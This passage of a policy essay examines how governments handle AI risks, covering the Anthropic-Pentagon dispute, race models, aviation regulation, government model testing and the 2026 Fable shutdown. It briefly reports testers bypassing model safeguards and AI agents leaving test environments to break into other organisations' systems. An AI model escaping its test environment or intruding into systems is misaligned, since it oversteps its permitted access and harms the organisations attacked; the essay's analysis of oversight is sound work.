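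Whether Anthropic was claiming such control depends on how its exclusions would have worked. A limit that both sides agree on in advance is much like any other product specification, and the Pentagon can buy something else for the excluded jobs. A supplier that has to approve each use has something closer to a veto. Michael claims that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Lin found no evidence that they had sought any role beyond the two exclusions. But if Michael's account is accurate, military commanders would have good reason to object to having to call the company for permission during a battle.

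The worry about reliability is reasonable too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. A model's training can make it refuse a request that its makers never considered, and tests may not find every such case. But that is true of every company's models, so it is a weak reason for excluding only one company. One refusal the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

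Excluding one supplier from the Pentagon's own purchases may also not be enough, because contractors' products can contain the supplier's technology. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with banned companies. But the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might well include the public version of Claude.

Anthropic's appeal to its own expertise is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. If a model makes too many mistakes to control a weapon, its maker is well placed to know, and the exclusion should end once the model is good enough. With surveillance, the danger is that Claude would do the job well, so Anthropic's objection is moral and political. It is fair to ask why a company should settle that question, or why the officials who would be doing the surveillance should. Congress could settle it by passing a law on AI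 surveillance, which would give "all lawful uses" a clearer meaning.

Neither ruling settled whether current AI is safe enough for autonomous weapons, what kinds of AI surveillance existing law allows, or whether the government could force Anthropic to supply Claude without its exclusions.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). OpenAI said it had accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but kept red lines similar to Anthropic's. Its published wording limited autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. A limit that depends on Pentagon policy is weaker than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon can change that policy. OpenAI also said it would run its own safety software and keep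 employees with security clearances involved. After criticism, it negotiated an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

Hegseth's January order applies to every AI contract, so the eight companies that agreed in May to put their technology on classified networks presumably accepted some form of "any lawful use", though most have not published their terms. Firms divided over military work, as Leung had forecast, but employees did not always side with their employers. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor.

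### What the government can do about an unwilling supplier

The Pentagon's gentlest way to influence a company's terms is to use its purchasing power. It can pay more or buy from a company with better terms. This does little damage to the wider economy and gives suppliers a reason to compete on terms as well as price. But it works only on companies that want the money, and Anthropic was prepared to lose its agreement.

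Excluding a supplier puts pressure on it through its other customers. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome told contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Exclusion may also discourage rivals from setting conditions, which the Pentagon would count as a benefit. But the armed forces lose a product they valued, the country damages one of its own frontier firms, and other technology companies may decide that defence work isn't worth the risk.

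Excluding a company can also make it harder for a government to protect against security risks. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. The White House discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model, even though the Pentagon officially considered Anthropic a danger to national security.

The government's harshest option is to compel a company to supply it. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before others. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but never did, so no court ruled on whether he could. The rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's usual terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its exclusions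 were such terms.

Ordering a company to retrain its model would go further than ordering it to sell the existing one. There is some precedent in Trump's use of the Act in 2020 to order General Motors, a carmaker, to produce ventilators, though the company was already preparing to make them. AI engineers who object to an order can resign, as some of Google's did over Maven, so the government might get the current model but damage the team that would have built its successor. Investors would also have to consider the risk of similar orders when deciding whether to fund American AI companies. If Amodei is right about how often Claude makes mistakes, forcing his company to allow the use of Claude in autonomous weapons would make accidents more likely.

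## Why is protection against accidents and structural risks left to the state?

It is less obvious why governments should protect people from the failures of a company's product than from enemies and criminals, since the company's engineers usually understand the product better than officials do. Leung argues that they should because this protection is a public good. She is right about much of it, but firms supply some safety without being ordered to, and governments create some of the danger themselves.

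### Malicious use, accidents and structural risks

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) sorts the risks from AI into three groups, and Leung uses much the same ones. Malicious use is the use of AI to cause harm on purpose, as when someone fakes a video of a politician to disrupt an election. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. A structural risk arises when AI changes people's incentives in a way that makes harm more likely, which can happen even when the technology works properly and nobody misuses it.

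The European railway system before the First World War is a historical example of a structural risk. Mobilisation plans depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly whether to call up everyone or no one, and replacing one general would not have changed that. On one prominent view, this helped to turn a crisis into a general war, though historians still debate it. AI might have a similar effect if it let one country track another's missile submarines. The second country might then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

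Some accidents also have structural causes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched off that braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Competition had therefore made the accident more likely. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company, and the charge did nothing to reduce the pressure on the engineers.

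An accident can still be somebody's fault. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online discussion, the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and also blame Boeing for them. He thinks "structural" sounds more as if no particular person or organisation was at fault.

### The public-good argument

The argument for leaving protection to the state has six premises:

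1. A measure that prevents a large accident protects everyone the accident might have hurt, whether or not they paid for it.
2. One person's safety does not use up anyone else's.
3. The firm that could take the measure pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit.
4. A firm that wants to maximise profit acts only if its own part of the benefit exceeds the cost.
5. The people who would get the rest cannot easily club together to pay the firm, because each would rather let the others pay. Economists call this free riding.
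6. A government can tax everyone to pay for the measure, or order the firm to take it.

Suppose a measure costs a firm $10 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $3 billion of harm. The measure prevents $30 million of expected harm. But the firm is worth $600 million and the accident would bankrupt it, so its own expected loss is 1% of $600 million, or $6 million. Taking the measure would leave the firm $4 million worse off on average, so it declines, even though the country as a whole would be $20 million better off.

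*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that even purely altruistic firms face the "unilateralist's curse", in which one firm's honest mistake is enough to cause harm. If five firms each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%.

Now suppose the accident would cross borders, and the $30 million benefit of protection would be split equally among five states. Each would gain $6 million, so none would pay the $10 million cost alone. If all five shared the cost, each would pay $2 million and have a net gain of $4 million. But a state that paid nothing while the other four covered the cost would keep the full $6 million.

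A measure can still be funded when some states free ride. Two of the five could pay $5 million each and still gain $1 million each, and neither would want to pull out, because the measure would then collapse. But every state would rather be one of the three that pay nothing. A large state may also act alone. If one of the five stood to receive $12 million of the benefit, it would pay the whole $10 million even if the others paid nothing. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors in this position. It suggests that great powers might supply some AI safety out of self-interest, but warns that uncoordinated action by each could also encourage racing.

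### Whose effort counts

So far the example has assumed that one payment buys the whole measure. But many kinds of protection depend on several people's efforts, which can combine in different ways. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates this with city walls. If everyone strengthens the same wall, safety depends on their total effort. If each builder is responsible for one stretch, safety depends on the weakest effort, because the enemy comes through the lowest stretch. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best effort.

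The economist Scott Barrett gives a global example of each in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. AI has examples of all three too, though its risks don't divide as neatly:

| Protection depends on | Barrett's example | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Slowing climate change | Slowing an industry whose developers each add to the danger |
| Best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Finding a reliable way to detect a deceptive model |
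| Weakest effort | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping a dangerous model from thieves when several firms have one |

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the shortage of a public good tends to be milder when supply depends on the weakest effort than when it depends on total effort, and worse when it depends on the best effort. People who each maintain a stretch of a defensive wall have a reason to do their part, because the enemy will come through any gap. With a search for a cure, where one success is enough, each laboratory can wait for another to find it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments.

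Barrett is nevertheless confident that someone would deflect the asteroid. This doesn't contradict Hirshleifer, because a single rich country would find it worth paying the entire cost to save itself from extinction. The five states in the example might all wait for someone else to pay the $10 million if each had $6 million at stake, but any of them would be willing to pay it if each had $60 million at stake.

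Protection that depends on the weakest effort can also fail because someone is willing but unable to contribute. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could help to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. That government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox now. Varian also shows that when people's costs differ, adding more people tends to make a system more reliable if it depends on their total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest effort. If more firms become able to build a dangerous model, protection that depends on the least careful firm would therefore tend to become less reliable.

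A government can therefore fund research when protection depends on the best effort, because one success is enough. When protection depends on the weakest effort, the government needs a minimum standard that binds every developer, and help for those who can't meet it. Preventing many AI accidents requires both, since one laboratory may discover a precaution but every developer then has to use it.

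### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition makes developers less careful. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

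Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The two effects balance when

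safety = μ / (e × number of teams)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because cutting corners gains little when skill matters much more.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
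| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding more teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Reducing enmity between teams always makes the race safer. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

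Information about capabilities increases the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its safety to stay ahead. In this model, teams are always safest when they know no team's capability, including their own. However, when enmity and μ are both low, they can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

That conclusion depends on teams choosing their level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. In this model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. AI companies watch each other's releases over years, so this model is probably the better guide to most of a race, though Armstrong and colleagues' model may fit a final sprint.

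Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms don't always need a government to restrain them. In their two-firm model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so they hold back out of self-interest if a disaster is likely enough and race if it is unlikely. When the risk is in between, either restraint or racing can last, and a government might help just by getting each firm to expect the other to hold back. But the firms in the model agree on how dangerous the technology is, and real companies often don't.

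*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate roughly how racing compares with a common rule. Three labs share the danger of a catastrophe, but each gains from arriving early. A racing lab will accept a month's delay only if it reduces the danger 33 times as much as the three labs would require if they decided together. The labs pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race, and in 69 months with a 6% chance under a common rule. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so these figures illustrate how much racing could matter and are not a forecast. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

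People in the industry describe their own position in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Anthropic has written that slowing down would likely be good if it could be done effectively, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A company risks little by saying this while its rivals are still racing. Still, a literature review, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), found that researchers who write about AI racing largely agree that competition weakens precautions and disagree mainly on whether anyone can enforce cooperation.

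### Why armed forces have accidents

Armed forces also race for superiority. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues that military superiority is not the same as security, because a stronger force may deter attacks but not accidents. New systems that are complex, opaque and interconnected will produce accidents, and other countries soon copy these systems, often with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. Danzig therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk that armed forces lose control of what they build. He thinks keeping a human "in the loop" helps little and will help less over time.

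Secrecy probably adds to the danger. Outside experts can't look for faults in a system they don't know about, and an armed force that hides an accident prevents others from learning from it. Speed is a problem because checking takes time. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". That is a structural risk, since a government could feel that it had to use a weapon it knew was unreliable.

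### Can firms sell safety?

Firms often make money from safety. Airlines want aircraft that don't break up in flight, and the Comet's maker lost its lead in passenger jets because of the plane's crashes. Suppose $9 million of the $30 million expected harm in the earlier example would fall on the firm's customers, and they would pay that much extra for a safer product. The firm would gain $15 million by spending $10 million, so the government wouldn't need to intervene. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety work also makes AI more capable, giving firms another reason to do it.

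Customers pay for safety that protects themselves, not strangers. If a drug company uses an AI model that could also help a terrorist make a pathogen, the company is in no more danger than anyone else. Customers also won't pay for safety they can't recognise, and few can inspect a frontier model. Nor can any customer slow the race to develop AI through what they buy.

### Liability and insurance

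A court can make a firm take account of harm to others by charging it for the damage. Varian shows that when protection depends on everyone's combined effort, the fine should equal the cost of a failure to everyone else and fall on whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply. When protection depends on whoever makes the least effort, strict liability, which makes a firm pay however careful it was, doesn't generally work. The court should instead set a standard of care and charge only those who fall below it.

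Bankruptcy limits how much liability can deter a firm. The firm in the example would lose all of its $600 million in the accident anyway, so the threat of a lawsuit for the other $2.4 billion gives it no further reason to prevent one. The government could instead require the firm to buy insurance for that sum. A fair premium would be 1% of $2.4 billion, or $24 million. An insurer that could check whether the firm had taken the $10 million safety measure would waive nearly all of the premium if it had, so the firm would save money by taking the measure.

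*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that such a mandate is justified and could even raise AI firms' profits by preventing a disaster that would turn the public against them. Nuclear power offers a precedent. American reactor operators have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool that pays for a serious accident at any of their plants, so each has some reason to care about the others' standards. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they also set up their own inspectorate. But the law caps their liability at roughly $16 billion per accident, and Congress would have to decide who paid for damage above that.

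Insurers would find AI risks harder to price because they have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. Structural risks may be uninsurable. If AI helped to start a war by making submarines easier to find, for example, nobody would know which developer to sue. Compulsory insurance also needs a law and someone to enforce it, so the state would still be providing the protection, with help from private inspectors.

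### Regulators who get it wrong

The public-good argument shows that firms will supply too little protection, but not that officials will do better. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane later killed 346 people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle to domestic regulation is usually that regulators lack resources and competence, which fits Leung's view that the state's weak point is innovation.

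An imperfect regulator can still be worth having. Suppose enforcing the measure in the example costs $5 million, on top of the firm's $10 million, and works only two-thirds of the time. The country spends $15 million to prevent $20 million of expected harm. If enforcement worked less than half the time, the country would be better off without it.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises, is harder to quantify. Anthropic's Amodei has called for binding rules on frontier AI, modelled on aviation. A company might request such rules because it is caught in a race and sincerely wants its rivals to be bound too, or because it wants to keep out newcomers, as some critics suspect. Armstrong and colleagues and Gan both find that a race with fewer competitors is usually safer, so a rule that protected the leading firms could reduce the danger while also allowing them to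 charge more. The best defence against capture is to base the rules on the size of the danger, so that they don't apply to a newcomer with a harmless product.

### When governments are the danger

Leaving the risk of an arms race to the state means leaving it to one of the participants. Governments drew up the mobilisation timetables of 1914, and governments order autonomous weapons. Nothing can bind every government the way a government can bind every firm in its territory.

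Private companies can't provide this protection because only governments can agree to limit their own armed forces. Danzig wants the United States to work with its opponents on accident reporting, shared controls and joint contingency plans, since a pathogen or AI system that one country releases by mistake may harm the others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to two treaties that held off dangers for at least a while. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 has greatly reduced the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

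It matters whether such agreements penalize free riding. The Montreal Protocol did so by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not punish countries that broke its limits. Canada signed it, exceeded its limit by more than 30%, and withdrew in 2011 without paying a penalty.

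## What do governments do to reduce these risks, and does it work?

Civil aviation offers the best evidence on whether governments can make a technology safer, because airlines count their flights and crashes are hard to hide. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, about 39 times lower.

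Governments contributed to this by approving designs, collecting reports of mistakes and investigating crashes.

A manufacturer can't sell an airliner until a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has certified the design. Its engineers have to list the ways each system could fail. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as less than one in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A failure right at the limit would then have about a 9% chance of happening even once. (An airliner has many systems that could fail, so the total risk is higher.)

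In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed there after the same misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The crash was a major reason the FAA and NASA set up a national system for reporting near misses in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Airlines must notify investigators of actual accidents immediately.

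Investigators then publish what they find. After the Comet crashes, British government scientists put a Comet's cabin in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, and every manufacturer could use the result. American investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. The board cannot make rules, so it has no rules of its own to defend when a crash is partly the regulator's fault.

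### How much credit does regulation deserve?

Some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Jet engines are much more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and airlines don't want to frighten their customers.

The case for regulation is clearest where officials made a whole industry adopt something a company had invented. In the late 1960s the engineer Don Bateman developed a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Some airlines bought it voluntarily. After the TWA crash, the FAA required it on all large airliners. According to a 2006 count, no passenger had died in American airspace since then because pilots unwittingly flew a large jet into the ground.

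Differences between countries also provide some evidence that oversight makes flying safer. Barnett and Reig Torra found that passengers in the riskiest group of countries were more than 30 times as likely to die per flight as those in the safest group, although airlines everywhere buy aircraft from much the same manufacturers. Weak oversight is one possible explanation, but the riskier countries are also poorer, with worse airports and less money for training.

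A study of workplaces comes closer to an experiment, because California chose some of its workplace safety inspections at random. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not inspected. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards and 26% lower injury costs, and the researchers could not detect any loss of jobs. So inspection by itself can reduce accidents, though by much less than the improvement in aviation, and nobody has worked out how much of the improvement in aviation came from regulation.

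### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. This kind of delegation had worked fairly well for decades.

Boeing gave this aircraft software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within seconds, so it didn't rate this failure as catastrophic, which would have triggered stricter requirements. During flight testing, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as in the original design. Key FAA officials didn't learn of the change, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 internal survey of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

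A faulty sensor reading set off the MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018, and the pilots lost control. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA did the same two days later.

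Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX failed badly. The FAA mistakenly delegated so much of the checking that it could no longer tell when one of Boeing's assumptions was wrong. Investigation worked better. It found the cause, the MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on delegated checking. Governments that regulate AI could easily make the FAA's mistake of delegating too much.

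### Government testers

Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Testers measure how much a model could help someone hack a network or make a weapon, and they try to get around its safeguards. They depend on developers to give them access to the models.

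By the end of 2025, the British institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though doing so was getting harder. Its experts needed ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in an OpenAI agent that together could have let an attacker control it remotely, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Government testing can clearly improve a product, but it is much harder to know whether it has prevented an attack.

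Testers' access to new models has since become less certain. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. In June, the US government had reportedly told the American testers to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Testers may still brief officials in private, but researchers elsewhere can't learn from unpublished results.

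### Eighteen days without Fable

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order may not be used to create a licensing system.

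Ten days later the Commerce Department blocked two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Within about a day, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreigner, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 after 18 days.

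The government had a plausible reason to worry. Five other companies also found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the shutdown prevented anything. The legal basis for the export controls is also doubtful, because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server doesn't take the software out of the country. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with more proportionate remedies.

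Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. In July the administration reportedly cleared a wider release. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer can regard such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The dispute is hard to resolve because the administration finished its testing framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished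 in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

The administration has since added a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House task force told developers in October to report incidents. The six companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An outside auditor should be more independent than Boeing's own employees were, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it.

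### Europe's first test

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

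A fine of that size may not deter a company. A company with €1 billion in sales faces a maximum of €30 million. If it thinks it has a 20% chance of paying that, its expected fine is €6 million, so it would save money by skipping a €10 million precaution. The threat of losing the European market is more serious.

In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The European Commission sent both companies questions in October, which Euronews called the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies.

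Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both occurred during testing, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. It is also unclear whether the companies had a duty to report the incidents. LawAI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning models set up for some use, and not for the models themselves.

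Both companies had disclosed the incidents publicly. If disclosure mainly leads to investigation, other companies may disclose less. Aviation regulators protect people who report honest mistakes but still punish deliberate violations, and AI regulators may need a similar policy.

### American states and Congress

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they must not punish employees who raise safety concerns. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

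SB 53 does not let California block a model, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a large developer would hardly notice. Companies also write their own frameworks, so they can lower their risk of breaking them by promising less. The law mainly gives outsiders something to check. How well that works will depend on how California implements the law, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines.

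The reporting duty has gaps too. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft and notes that the state definitions of a critical incident focus on actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade control. Under SB 53, an incident qualifies as a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, whereas aviation's near-miss system is meant to catch problems before anyone is hurt.

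The Trump administration has tried to override state rules. The Hoover Institution lists a December 2025 executive order and a March 2026 legislative framework among these attempts. Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

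| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on the pace of progress |

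The original FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties and would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revised version has lost its original Republican co-leader. Only the SAFE AI Act has Republican support, from a single backer. Its emergency powers for the government to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months, by which time several generations of models may have come out.

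### China's filing system

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to file any generative AI service that could influence public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. They also have to pass a security assessment. Under guidance issued in 2024, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model has to refuse at least 95% of sampled questions it shouldn't answer, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

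The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, it reported taking action against 960,000 pieces of content and more than 3,500 AI products. The system has real power over what reaches the Chinese public. But the list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", so a high pass rate partly shows that models avoid embarrassing the Communist Party. Counts of banned products also don't show whether harm fell. And the 2023 rules, like the EU's, exempt research that companies don't offer to the public.

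### Waymo and the freeways

Driverless cars are easier to judge because their makers record the miles they drive. California makes companies earn permission in stages. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies that may test with a driver on board, but only six that may test without one. In 2023 the state suspended the permits of Cruise, owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the state found that the company had withheld information. General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

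On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of its cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Earlier corrections had not stopped Waymo's cars from entering construction zones. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries at the Burlingame site. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in every market, though the order covered only California.

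Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. If that is right, some passengers who switched to ordinary cars may have been less safe. But much of Waymo's driving has been on city streets, so the average is weak evidence of how safe its cars are at freeway roadworks. Because every car in the fleet runs much the same software, they may all repeat the same mistake, which is a good reason to act before someone gets hurt.

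California could keep Waymo off freeways while leaving it on city streets because the company's permit allowed such conditions. In June the Commerce Department had no comparable permit for Fable, and its order ended up affecting every user in the world.

### Which risks get the attention?

Governments pay most attention to malicious use, somewhat less to accidents and very little to structural risks:

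| Measure | Malicious use | Accidents | Structural risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Main concern | Little | None |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| EU rules for the most powerful models | Yes | Yes | Little |
| California's driverless-car permits | Little | Main concern | None |

These ratings are rough. The June order mostly addresses hacking, and the Congressional Research Service sees American policy shifting from making AI behave well to protecting AI and everyone else from attackers. The summer's incidents moved accidents up the list, since the later accord deals with companies' control over their own models.

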